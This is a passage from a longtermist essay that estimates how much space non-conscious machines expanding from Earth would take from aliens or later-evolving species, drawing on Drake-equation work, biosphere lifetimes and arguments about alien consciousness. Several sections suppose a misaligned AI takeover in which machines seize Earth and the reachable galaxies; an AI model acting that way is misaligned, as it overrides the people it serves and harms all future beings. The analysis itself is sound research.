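For someone who counts only causal effects, Riché puts the share taken from others at no more than 50% on Cook's starting beliefs and no more than 1% on Finnveden's. The 1% is weak evidence that the universe is empty, because Finnveden chose extremely pessimistic starting beliefs about life to show that the anthropic argument could overcome them. Without that argument, those beliefs imply an almost empty universe. The 50% is a more useful ceiling, though the true figure would probably be lower, because a civilization with no rivals gets the most territory and so counts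 the most.

Riché suggests that people who can't decide whether to count their copies' choices may end up acting as if they did, because far more is at stake if those choices count. This argument treats units of value in the two theories as comparable, so the theory with the larger stakes almost automatically determines the decision. Riché doesn't present it as rigorous, and anyone who distrusts wagers on enormous stakes can reject it. The 84% is therefore conditional, and calling it the probability that aliens would use our galaxies would be misleading.

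### A sceptical estimate and a lower limit

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) estimated how likely we are to be alone without giving any weight to the fact that we exist. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. People usually approach it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilization stays detectable.

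If we put a single best guess into each factor, the equation often predicts many civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead drew each factor at random from the range that current science allows, and repeated this many times. The average was about 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, because a minority of draws produced enormous numbers. But more than half of the draws gave fewer than one civilization in the galaxy, and 38% gave fewer than one in the entire observable universe. After accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations, they put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%, depending on how much they assumed the lack of detections rules out.

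Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, where their range is as wide as Finnveden's. If life instead arises on between 1% and 100% of suitable planets, even their lowest values for every other factor would give about 7,000 civilizations in the observable universe. Nobody has shown that life arises that easily, but a range covering hundreds of powers of ten may exaggerate our ignorance. This disagreement will probably last until biologists understand how life began.

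The opposite view is that our existence counts against an empty universe. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, treat humanity as the result of a counting experiment. If n is the expected number of communicating civilizations in the observable universe, including us, the chance of at least one is

**1 − exp(−n)**

When n is 0.051, this chance is 5%. Baak and Snoek therefore exclude lower values of n with 95% confidence, because a theory that makes humanity so unlikely fits badly with our existence. They reran the simulation of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord and discarded every draw with n below 0.051. In their rerun, this reduced the share of draws with n below 1 from 26% to 2.4%.

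The remaining 97.6% is the share of draws in which we should expect more than one civilization, not the chance that others exist. When the expected number, n, is only slightly above one, we would often be alone. Baak and Snoek calculate that if n is exactly 1, the chance that somebody else exists, given that we do, is 42%. That chance is 2.5% at the lower limit of n and 92.5% at n = 4. They also leave out the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilizations, which would count against the highest values of n.

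Their limit depends on an argument by Daniel Whitmire, who rejects Carter's view that our existence is no evidence of how easily life arises. Whitmire holds that we should judge evidence by how likely it was before it happened. If a coin has landed heads twenty times, we should ask how probable that was for a fair coin, even though we now know the result. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that people dispute whether this reasoning applies to our own existence.

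The dispute is reasonable, because all observers find at least one civilization in their own observable universe. If the whole universe is large enough, some civilizations will exist even when n is one in a billion, and each could use the same argument to rule out the true value. The limit works if we can treat our observable universe as a region chosen in advance. This makes it similar to self-indication, which also penalizes low values of n in proportion to how low they are, so people who reject self-indication will probably reject the limit too.

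Even if we accept that our existence is evidence of other civilizations, it tells us little about how much of the space we took would otherwise have gone to them. The reachable universe has only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable one. If each region the size of the observable universe had on average one other expanding civilization, all starting now, the chance that one could reach any particular galaxy would be about 4.5%, even at nearly the speed of light. So the observable universe could easily contain other civilizations even if we would take almost no space from them.

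### Territory multiplied by displaced share

The total loss to others is territory multiplied by displaced share, so it is small both when aliens are very rare and when they are very common. On Finnveden's averages, it is 5% × 64%, or about 3% of the reachable universe:

| Part of the reachable universe | If non-conscious machines expand from Earth | If Earth leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Others settle it first | Others settle it |
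| 3.2% | Machines hold it | Others settle it later |
| 1.8% | Machines hold it | It stays empty |

Others end up with about 95% of the space if the machines expand and about 98% if they don't. That loss is proportionally small but still amounts to many galaxies. An expansion at 80% of the speed of light could reach about half of the 20 billion galaxies Ord counts as reachable, and 3.2% of that half is roughly 300 million.

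The 3% is an average over very different universes. At the median value of f, the loss is only about 0.5%, because the machines get no more than that. The average is higher because the loss is larger in universes with somewhat fewer aliens. In the rough model from the previous section, the loss peaks at around a fifth of the reachable universe, when expanding civilizations fill between 4% and 10% of space today.

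That peak also limits the expected loss for someone who prefers self-sampling. On Cook's middle prior, such a person might think there is a 15% chance that aliens exist. Even if they were always at the density that makes the loss largest, the expected loss would be 15% of a fifth, or about 3% of the reachable universe. It would probably be much less, but the two rules differ less on the size of the loss than on whether aliens exist.

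Self-sampling and self-indication give very different estimates of the displaced share. Under self-sampling, the machines would most likely take the whole reachable universe, and even a loss of 3% of it would be less than 4% of their territory. Under self-indication, they would take about 5% of the reachable universe, and others would have used most of that 5%. If aliens use space as well as we would, averting a takeover is about 2.8 times as valuable as averting a quiet extinction under self-indication, and at most 1.04 times as valuable under self-sampling. The choice of rule therefore matters more for setting priorities between the two risks than for the claim that a non-conscious expansion is worse than an open universe, which requires only some chance that others would have come and used the space well.

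## Life that could arise later on Earth and on planets inside the territory

A non-conscious civilization could prevent new conscious beings from evolving by taking over the planets where they would have arisen, even if no others exist today. Another intelligent species might otherwise evolve on Earth after humans die out, and others might evolve on planets that are now lifeless or have yet to form.

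Finnveden's displaced share of 64% includes part of this loss, because the simulation lets civilizations start on planets inside what would be Earth's territory. But the simulation stops when the universe is about 60 billion years old, and it doesn't include a second civilization on Earth. Earth should be considered separately because it already has animals, whereas the typical planet in the simulation probably has no life.

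### How long Earth stays habitable

The Sun is slowly brightening, which warms the Earth. Warming speeds up weathering, in which carbon dioxide dissolved in rain reacts with rock and ends up buried under the sea. Removing carbon dioxide keeps the planet cooler but leaves less for plants, so land plants will eventually either starve or overheat. The land animals that depend on them will die too.

Most older estimates had plants dying from a lack of carbon dioxide in about a billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used newer evidence that weathering depends only weakly on temperature. In their model, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and for a time even rises, so plants last until heat kills them in 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. The upper figure assumes that plants can live at 65°C. One grass survives that temperature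 around its roots for hours a day, with help from a virus-infected fungus.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) got similar dates from a three-dimensional climate model in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. If weathering removes enough carbon dioxide to keep the temperature constant, the gas falls after 1.35 billion years to the level usually considered too low for plants to survive. Plants that could live on a tenth of that amount would last 1.84 billion years. If carbon dioxide stays constant instead, heat kills most land plants after 1.68 billion years and the rest after 1.87 billion.

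Volcanoes could shorten these times. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that plants are still likely to last at least a billion years. But if volcanic emissions vary as much as they did over the past billion years, plants have a significant chance of dying out sooner.

A technological species probably has less time than plants, since large animals would struggle long before the average temperature reached 65°C. Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, uses 1.3 billion years as the time until sustained heat would kill humans. Oxygen might run out earlier. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) cites a calculation that it will fall to 1% of today's level in about 1.08 billion years. That calculation used the older view of weathering,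 so the date would probably be later if plants last longer. A billion years seems a reasonable estimate, though Ord told Big Think that complex life has only about 500 million years.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Opinions differ widely on whether another technologically capable species would evolve. In a 2023 comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably put the chance at 90%, though he did not offer this as his own estimate. Ord told Big Think that re-evolution is "a much smaller chance than people imagine". In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, discussed a world in which every animal larger than a lizard had died. He thought it more likely than not that the lizards'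 descendants would eventually travel to space, but was less sure about a world with only plants.

The odds depend on which species survive, because evolution only has to repeat the steps that the catastrophe undid. For example, the Aldabra rail, a flightless bird on an island in the Indian Ocean, died out when the sea covered the island. It evolved again after the water fell because the flying species it descended from still lived on Madagascar.

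Whitmire estimates how long the next technological species would take to evolve from how long ours took from the same starting point. If the great apes survived, it would take about 7 million years, the time since humans and apes last shared an ancestor. If all land life died, it would take about 360 million years. If all life that uses oxygen died, evolution might have to repeat 2.5 billion years of history, and Earth would probably become uninhabitable before that happened.

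We can turn an average wait W into a probability. If the species is equally likely to appear in any year, the chance that it appears within the available time T is

**1 − exp(−T/W)**

| Situation | Average wait | Chance within 500 million years | Chance within 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes survive | 7 million years | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| All land life dies | 360 million years | 75% | 94% |
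| Technological species are rare accidents | 10 billion years | 5% | 10% |

Whitmire's waiting times therefore support something like MacAskill's 90%, even after a terrible catastrophe, but they come from the one lineage that succeeded. The chimpanzee and gorilla lineages had the same 7 million years without developing radio. Australia's mammals didn't develop it either, despite spending more than 30 million years cut off from other continents. Counting the lineages that failed would make the average wait much longer, but with only one success we can't say how much longer.

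Whitmire also argues from convergent evolution, the tendency of unrelated species to evolve the same feature. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and high general intelligence evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris also thinks that self-aware intelligence is a likely result of evolution. However, Whitmire's four examples of intelligence are all primates, which started with grasping hands and fairly large brains, so they are weak evidence about how animals such as lizards might evolve, though good evidence about other monkeys. In *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?*, Bussiere (2016) objects that evolution favours intelligence only when it helps animals survive and reproduce, so there's no reason to expect our successors to be especially clever.

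Whitmire also argues that humans appeared early, after only about 22% of the time during which land animals will exist. If technological species were very unlikely, Whitmire would expect ours to have appeared near the end. This expectation holds if several unlikely steps had to happen in order after animals reached land. If only one unlikely step was needed, it was equally likely to happen at any time, so arriving in the first 22% would be mildly lucky at most.

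Most catastrophes would leave complex cells and animals alive, so a second civilization on Earth could be likely even if life almost never begins on other planets. This depends on how hard it is for clever animals to evolve into a technological species. If that step usually takes many billions of years, the survival of monkeys wouldn't make a second civilization much more likely.

A new species would also need materials. Whitmire points out that our iron and aluminium would still be here, perhaps in the buried remains of skyscrapers. Coal and oil might be scarce, in which case the species could burn wood and move straight to water, wind and solar power. Industry would probably develop more slowly, but even a 100,000-year delay would be trivial on this timescale.

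### What different catastrophes leave behind

Humans live on every continent, store food and build shelters. A disaster that killed all humans would probably also kill many animals that have none of these advantages, and Christiano's rough impression was that it would destroy most of the ecosystem.

A disease is the most likely exception, because it can infect some species and spare others. According to the same article by Bussiere in The Conversation, the great apes would be in particular danger, since they are the animals most likely to catch whatever killed us and their populations are already fragile. If monkeys survived, evolution would have to repeat roughly the last 30 million years of our ancestry.

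A nuclear war could kill people far from any target if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. If the darkness lasted long enough to starve everyone, the closest precedent would be the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. By Whitmire's figures, about 75% of species died out then, and the number of species took around 5 million years to recover. In The Week's *What would happen to Earth if humans went extinct?*, Oxford palaeobiologist Erin Saupe gives a typical range of 2 to 5 million years for this kind of recovery. It took 66 million years for humans to evolve from the small mammals that survived the asteroid.

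An AI takeover might do little harm to wildlife at first. But if the machines kept growing, they would have uses for the land, the sunlight and eventually the planet's material. Even if they kept Earth as a nature reserve, they would already control the rest of the galaxy by the time another intelligent species evolved there.

| Catastrophe | What probably survives on Earth | What evolution has to repeat | Space beyond Earth |
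|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills humans and apes | Monkeys and most other animals | About 30 million years | Open |
| Nuclear war that kills everyone | Small mammals, birds and reptiles | About 66 million years | Open |
| AI takeover, after which the machines break down | Whatever they had not yet destroyed | Depends on the damage | Open |
| AI takeover, after which the machines expand | Perhaps nothing | Successors never evolve or can't leave | Taken |

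The extra 36 million years after a nuclear war would reduce the space a successor species could reach by only about 0.7%. For later life, pandemics and nuclear wars are therefore similarly bad, unless one of them destroys the result of a step that evolution rarely takes. The expanding machines are much worse for later life than either.

Whitmire has a more pessimistic argument about all such disasters. If technological species usually died out without ruining their planets, others would evolve after them, and most would find that they weren't the first. We seem to be the first on Earth. Starting from even odds that such species typically destroy their biospheres when they die out, Whitmire raises the probability to between 82% and 96%. This assumes that a living planet would produce about 5 to 23 technological species. If a second one is unlikely anyway, being first is no surprise and isn't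 evidence of what our extinction would do to other animals.

### Planets elsewhere

Most of the planets that will ever exist may not have formed yet. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (Behroozi and Peeples, 2015) estimates that Earth formed after about 80% of the similar planets that exist today. However, only 8% of the gas around galaxies had turned into stars by the time Earth formed. If the rest eventually forms stars too, Earth will be older than at least 92% of similar planets. For the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda, the figure is 61%.

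From this they calculate that there is at most an 8% chance that ours is the only civilization the universe will ever have. A lone civilization would have only an 8% chance of arising on one of the earliest 8% of planets, whereas the first of 25 civilizations would have an 88% chance. But they start by assuming that totals of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 civilizations are about equally likely. Someone who thinks life's origin may be as improbable as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allow would start out much more confident that we are alone, and the argument would change their view much less.

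Behroozi and Peeples expect most of the new planets to form between 100 billion and a trillion years from now. For much of that time, cosmic expansion will have cut galaxy groups off from one another, so a civilization that arose then could use only the resources of its own group. Machines that had settled the group earlier could use up the gas or occupy the planets, which would prevent that civilization from arising.

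Their count includes only stars between 0.6 and 1.4 times the Sun's mass, which make up 14.8% of all stars. Most of the others are red dwarfs, which account for most of the 95% of stars that outlast the Sun. Astronomers disagree about whether planets around red dwarfs can support complex life. Red dwarfs are so dim that a planet has to orbit very close to stay warm, so the star's gravity will probably lock one side in permanent daylight. Young red dwarfs also produce violent flares and shine much more brightly than older ones, which could strip away a planet's air and boil off its water. But a thick atmosphere could carry heat to the dark side, the stars grow calmer with age, and some planets might keep or later regain enough water. Our living around a Sun-like star is some further reason to doubt that complex life can arise around red dwarfs.

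We can estimate what depends on this with round numbers. Suppose that Sun-like stars make up 15% of the total and support life for an average of 15 billion years, while red dwarfs make up 80% and could do so for 1,000 billion. By the rule that the chance of intelligent life grows as Tⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps, habitable red dwarfs would increase the number of future civilizations as follows:

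| Hard steps (n) | Civilizations around red dwarfs for each one around a Sun-like star |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 360 |
| 2 | 24,000 |
| 6 | 470 billion |

These ratios hold only while each planet's chance of success is small. They also exaggerate the loss of territory, because the first civilization to spread through a group of galaxies would prevent most later ones from arising, just as the machines would. A group's territory would be filled as long as the group eventually produced one such civilization.

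With one hard step, including red dwarfs multiplies the expected number of expanding civilizations per group by about 360. If we expect 0.01 per group from Sun-like stars alone, red dwarfs would raise this to about 3.6, and the chance of at least one from 1% to 97%. If we expect 3 without red dwarfs, the chance is 95% and can hardly rise. If we expect one in a trillion groups to produce any, multiplying by 360 still leaves almost every group empty. The dispute over red dwarfs therefore matters most if intelligent life is moderately rare. Red dwarfs could then bring the displaced share close to 1 in regions that no present-day alien would ever have reached.

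If civilizations usually stay on their home planets, one that arises on a planet orbiting a red dwarf would not prevent others from arising elsewhere. The number of lives at stake would then rise with the number of inhabited planets around red dwarfs, although their inhabitants would use only a tiny fraction of the energy available.

### A worked example

Bruce Tonn, in *Futures Sustainability* (2007), suggested comparing humanity with its possible successors by multiplying the chance that intelligent life evolves again by the chance that the new species avoids its own extinction. To apply this to space, we also need to allow for the time lost.

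Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. There is a 50% chance that another technological species evolves, after 300 million years, and a 50% chance that it then survives and builds a good civilization in space. The 300-million-year delay shrinks the reachable volume by about 5.4%. The expected share of our reachable space that the successors use is therefore

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.946 = 0.24**

If there are no aliens and the successors use space as well as we would, a quiet extinction loses 76% of the value of a good future from Earth, while non-conscious expansion loses all of it. Preventing the expansion is then about 1.3 times as valuable as preventing the extinction. If aliens would already have used 64% of the space, successors might use 24% of the remaining 36%, bringing the total share used to about 73%.

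| Chance of re-evolution | Share successors use if there are no aliens | Value of averting a takeover compared with averting extinction, no aliens | The same comparison if aliens would use 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.05 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 24% | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 43% | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |

The figures that leave out aliens matter most under the self-sampling assumption, where displacing rivals raised this ratio to at most 1.04. The chance of a second civilization on Earth could easily make a bigger difference than aliens do, and that chance doesn't depend on how often life begins elsewhere.

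The last column is less reliable. If intelligence evolves again easily on Earth, it may also evolve easily on other planets, so both shares may be high together. In that case, a successor setting out 300 million years late would find much of the space already taken by others.

Successors might also build non-conscious machines. If aliens would always have used the space well, a high enough risk of this could make the successors' expansion do more harm than good, as with humanity's. That would not be true if aliens fail as often as the successors do.

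Christiano suggested improving the successors' chances by leaving them a message about the dangers we failed to avoid. Continents move and rock wears away, so the hard part is making the message easy to find. One proposal was to bury it at a large magnetic anomaly in Russia. Christiano thought $100 million was a realistic budget and had earlier guessed that a message might raise the successors' odds of survival by one percentage point. In the example without aliens, that increase would be worth about 95 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies in expectation, if humanity had died out and left Earth habitable.

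### If the machines later produce conscious minds

A civilization with no conscious members might later produce conscious minds. It could create them on purpose, for example because its makers had told it to revive humanity from stored genomes, or because a neighbouring civilization that valued such minds offered something in return. To predict how aliens would behave, it might simulate the evolution of other species in enough detail that the simulated animals could feel pain. Or it might redesign its machines for efficiency over millions of years and end up with some that were conscious, without noticing or caring.

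Strictly speaking, such a civilization would no longer be non-conscious. But nobody choosing between risks today could know whether this would happen, so the possibility affects how we should rank a takeover by machines that feel nothing at the start.

Even a small number of conscious minds would make an AI civilization better or worse than a permanently empty universe, rather than equal to it. By Bostrom's figures, the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once, so a civilization that used a billionth of its computing power for simulations could still run 10²⁹ of them. The civilization would be far better than an empty universe if their lives were good, and far worse if they were miserable. In a comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, MacAskill notes that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something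 valueless.

Compared with a universe left open, the same minds would hardly matter unless they used a large share of the resources. In the middle row of the worked example, adding successors to the aliens raises the break-even share from 64% to 73% of the machines' territory, so minds that used a billionth of it would not change the ranking. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could disagree, because if a miserable life counts a hundred times as much as a good one, using 1% of the resources for miserable lives does more harm than shutting out everyone else.

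The machines could still make up for the lost value if they became a flourishing conscious civilization, even if this happened late. Red dwarfs can burn for trillions of years, so most of their fuel would remain after ten billion years. A 10% chance of this change would raise the takeover's expected value from 0 to almost 0.1, compared with 0.73 for the open universe. The chance would have to be about 73% for the two to be equal. Machines whose goals had no place for anyone's welfare seem unlikely to have such a high chance of changing by accident, though a civilization deliberately designed to bring conscious life back might.

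## Whether the displaced civilizations would be conscious and good

Most of the sums so far set a, the value that other civilizations would create per unit of space, equal to 1. They assume that aliens would use a galaxy exactly as well as a good civilization from Earth. We can test this by splitting the number in two:

**a = c × w**

Here c is the share of the lost space that would have gone to civilizations with conscious members, and w is the average value those civilizations would have created per unit of space. Non-conscious aliens still count towards the displaced share q, because they would have taken the space, but they would have created nothing of value with it. If half of the space would have gone to conscious aliens, and they would have used it 60% as well as we would, a is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If q is 0.64, the loss per unit of space is then 0.19 instead of 0.64.

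### Would aliens feel anything?

The most general argument for expecting conscious aliens extends Copernicus's discovery that Earth isn't at the centre of the universe. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) apply the idea to species whose behaviour is as sophisticated as ours. If there are many such species and only humans are conscious, we have been inexplicably lucky. Unless we find evidence of that luck, we should assume that others are conscious too.

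The same two philosophers give rough numbers in a 2026 working paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. They count a species as sophisticated if it pursues complex goals, communicates in complex ways and cooperates. They assume that at least a thousand such species arise at some time in the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. Humans would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of these species were, but less so if 20% were. The argument therefore counts against a very low share of conscious species but says little about whether the share is 20% or 100%, which makes a fivefold difference to a. (Anyone who thinks we are probably alone can reject the starting number, but then there is hardly anyone to displace.)

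Pober and Schwitzgebel also see no reason why only our chemistry should produce experience. Life in clouds of sulfuric acid, for example, might use silicon in many of its molecules. It would be odd if evolution produced sophisticated behaviour in many kinds of material and experience in only one.

But the species that evolves on a planet may not be what spreads to other galaxies, as the philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020; first published in 2016). She thinks the greatest intelligences in the universe may well be machines. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and machines are easy to back up and can survive journeys between stars. Judging by our own history, the change from biological to artificial intelligence may take only a few hundred years, and the oldest civilizations could be billions of years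 older than ours.

Schneider gives several reasons why such machines might feel nothing. Silicon may lack whatever property of living tissue produces experience. Engineers may also avoid building conscious machines, since a company that sells robots to clean up nuclear reactors wouldn't want to be accused of slavery. A superintelligence might also get rid of its own consciousness to save effort. Humans need conscious attention mostly for unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road needs very little. A machine that had mastered every field might not need conscious attention at all.

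Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, agrees that machines will probably take over but is more hopeful that they will be conscious. He doubts that a superintelligence would run out of unfamiliar problems, because it might have to outthink other superintelligences, and there is no obvious limit to how hard that could get. He also notes that many scientific theories link consciousness to sharing information widely within a mind, which a large AI would need to do to coordinate its parts and act coherently.

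Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog challenged both points. One argued that the first superintelligence would copy itself without errors and never let a rival appear, so it would have no competitors to outthink. Schwitzgebel replied that distant parts of such a civilization couldn't coordinate and might split into competitors. Another reader, who builds AI architectures, said that routines for sharing information seem no more likely to produce experience than routines for recognizing objects. Schwitzgebel answered that he meant information sharing as a sign of consciousness, not a guarantee of it, in a system that already seems a plausible candidate.

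The argument from efficiency seems the weakest of Schneider's reasons, because it holds only if whatever accompanies consciousness in human brains also accompanies it in every other kind of mind. The argument about engineers has a different problem. They can avoid building conscious machines only if they know which machines are conscious, and nobody on Earth has a reliable test. Schneider has been more optimistic elsewhere. According to the abstract of her chapter *Alien Minds* (2009), superintelligent aliens are likely to be conscious, though we can't be certain.

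### Earth's outcome as evidence about aliens

Someone who puts the chance that a civilization ends up non-conscious at, say, 20% would need to revise that estimate after supposing that Earth's own civilization has ended up that way.

Whatever removed experience from Earth's civilization has probably affected other civilizations too. If silicon can't support consciousness, it can't do so anywhere. If competition favours machines that don't use resources on feeling, or if engineers find such machines cheaper and less troublesome, aliens with similar technology face similar pressures. The Copernican argument then supports the opposite conclusion, because we have no more reason to think our successors are unusual in lacking experience than that we are unusual in having it. A non-conscious civilization from Earth is therefore evidence that many of the civilizations it displaces would have been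 non-conscious too.

We can see how strong this effect might be by comparing two hypotheses:

- Civilizations always stay conscious. We give this a probability of 75%.
- Civilizations usually lose consciousness, and 80% of those that expand are non-conscious. We give this a probability of 25%.

Before we know anything about Earth's future, the chance that a given alien civilization is non-conscious is 25% × 80%, or 20%. If Earth's civilization turns out to be non-conscious, that rules out the hypothesis that civilizations always stay conscious. Only the second hypothesis is left, so the chance for each alien civilization rises to 80%.

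If conscious aliens use space as well as we would, a falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The estimated loss per unit of space then falls by three quarters, from 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.51 to 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.13, because most of the displaced civilizations would not have been conscious.

The example is extreme because a single non-conscious civilization completely rules out the more hopeful hypothesis. Suppose instead that accidents happen even in the hopeful case, so that 5% of civilizations lose consciousness, while in the other case 65% do. The starting chance is still 20%, but learning about Earth raises it only to 54%. In general, if x is the unknown fraction of expanding civilizations that are non-conscious, the chance after learning about Earth is

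**(average of x²) ÷ (average of x)**

If we knew that x was exactly 20%, we would learn nothing about x from Earth's outcome, and the chance would stay at 20%. The more uncertain we are about x, the more we learn from that outcome.

| Chance that a displaced civilization is non-conscious | a | Loss per unit of space | Averting a takeover compared with averting extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.64 | 2.8 times as good |
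| 20% | 0.8 | 0.51 | 2.0 times |
| 54% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | equally good |

The last column assumes that humanity would certainly do well after being saved from extinction. If four out of five civilizations ended up non-conscious and humanity faced the same odds, saving it from a pandemic would gain only 0.2 − 0.13 = 0.07 per unit of space. Replacing a takeover with a future that we knew to be good would still gain 1, about 14 times as much. So the correlation makes it less important whether aliens are displaced and more important whether Earth's civilization stays conscious.

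The size of the correlation depends on why Earth's civilization lost consciousness. Limits on what silicon can do would apply everywhere, and competition would exist almost everywhere. But if one company released a dangerous system after ignoring its own tests, while several others were about to build safe and conscious ones, we would learn much less about aliens, although we would still have some evidence that civilizations tend to be careless.

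Schneider suggests an experiment that surgeons might one day perform, replacing parts of the brain that support attention or working memory with silicon chips. If patients lost some kind of experience whenever the replacement was silicon, but not when it was made of living neurons, that would be evidence about silicon minds anywhere. But the results would be hard to interpret, because a chip that did exactly the same job as the lost neurons would make the patient report that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it reasonable to doubt such reports, and also doubt that a silicon chip could ever do exactly the same job as a neuron.

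Schwitzgebel and Pober seem at first to treat alien machines differently from Earth's. In the Nautilus interview *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel doubts that today's chatbots are conscious, even if they count as sophisticated, because their makers design them to imitate the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness in humans. That makes the behaviour poor evidence of consciousness. Alien machines can't be imitating humans, and he and Pober tentatively give even robotic alien probes the benefit of the doubt.

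However, this difference exists only because we know how engineers built Earth's AI systems and know nothing about alien ones. If alien engineers also trained their first AI systems to imitate their makers, the same doubt applies to the probes those systems later sent out. Aliens who saw a probe from Earth would have no reason to suspect imitation and might well assume it was conscious. It is sensible to give an unfamiliar machine the benefit of the doubt, but doing so shouldn't persuade us that alien successors are usually conscious if ours are not.

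A correlation below 100% can't remove the loss entirely. By the earlier estimate, non-conscious machines from Earth would take roughly 300 million galaxies from other civilizations. If only a fifth of those galaxies would have gone to conscious aliens, the expected loss is still about 60 million galaxies.

Conversely, in the example with 75% and 25%, learning that Earth's civilization stayed conscious would lower the chance that each alien civilization is non-conscious from 20% to 5%. Oddly, a good civilization from Earth would therefore displace better neighbours, on average, than a non-conscious one would. It would still gain 1 − 0.64 × 0.95, or about 0.39 per unit of space, because it would put good lives of its own there.

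### What conscious aliens would do with the space

Even if aliens are conscious, they may not use their galaxies for anything good. Riché suggests that, without specific evidence, we should expect a spacefaring civilization descended from humans to create about as much value per unit of resources as any other. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. MacAskill thinks one could reasonably hold a similar view.

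The hypothesis rests partly on how little we know about the way a species' character affects what its descendants do millions of years later. We may be able to predict almost nothing from human ancestry. Riché also argues that the civilizations that count most have passed through similar filters. Their ancestors had to dominate a planet, develop science and industry, cooperate in large groups, and build advanced AI before their rivals did. Riché guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value as one from Earth.

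Evolution gives some further reason to expect aliens to be conscious and good. Animals that find injury painful and food pleasant tend to survive, so aliens may well have something like pain and pleasure. Cooperation can also evolve through helping relatives, returning favours, or behaving well to earn a good reputation, and none of these depends on being human. But members of a group can cooperate with each other while harming outsiders, as humans do when they run factory farms.

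Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human ancestry matters more than this. They suggest that what we would want after careful reflection may depend partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain. If so, our descendants are more likely than aliens to share those preferences, and with powerful technology they could shape whole galaxies to match. Similarly, Finnveden says that people who think there are no moral facts for everyone to discover have less reason to expect aliens to arrive at their values, although some goals may be common to many species.

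This disagreement is partly about what we are measuring. Someone who cares only about happiness and suffering can accept that aliens might do about as well as us, since happiness doesn't require human jokes or music. But someone who thinks a good future needs particular kinds of love, humour and art might put w at 0.1 or less. Not knowing what aliens are like doesn't make the two civilizations equal for this second person, because their standard comes from human civilization. Riché's figure of 95% or more therefore seems too high for anyone who gives the human-centred view a serious chance. With even odds between w = 1 and w = 0.1, for example, the average is 0.55.

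Tomasik doubts that we can say much about whether aliens would be kinder than us, as does Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021. Tomasik points out that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilization than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a much less compassionate one. On balance, he expects a random species to care less about compassion than humans do, because humans seem unusual in valuing it so much. But a civilization descended from humans might run more minds like our own, and so cause more of what we would recognize as suffering.

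Tomasik's colleague Simon Knutsson suggested that any species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly, so it might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that an authoritarian government or fierce loyalty to one's own group could also stop people from fighting, and neither requires much compassion.

DiGiovanni notes that we have only one example of a species that might colonize space. Humans have gradually extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some extent, to other animals. They have also committed genocide and rapidly expanded factory farming, and they show an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate. It's unclear how common impartial concern for others would be. It may have arisen from a few peculiar human cultures, or economic development may commonly produce such cultures. DiGiovanni concludes that,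 with so much uncertainty, it may be better to work on making future lives good than on raising or lowering the chance of extinction.

### Selection for expansion

The aliens who matter here are the ones who expand, and they may not be typical. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that some values help a civilization take more territory than others, so the civilizations that hold the most space will tend to have those values. This selection can happen between civilizations, as the ones keenest on expansion get more galaxies, or within a civilization, as its most expansionist members gradually gain control of its resources. Buhler expects selection within civilizations to be much stronger, unless a civilization locks in its values early.

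Buhler (2023) argues in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* that compassion puts space settlers at a disadvantage. Settlers who want to avoid causing suffering have to spend time and resources checking that their plans won't cause any, and they may decide not to settle some places at all, while settlers who don't care about suffering have neither constraint. If Buhler is right, the aliens who would otherwise have used the space are more likely than average to be indifferent to suffering.

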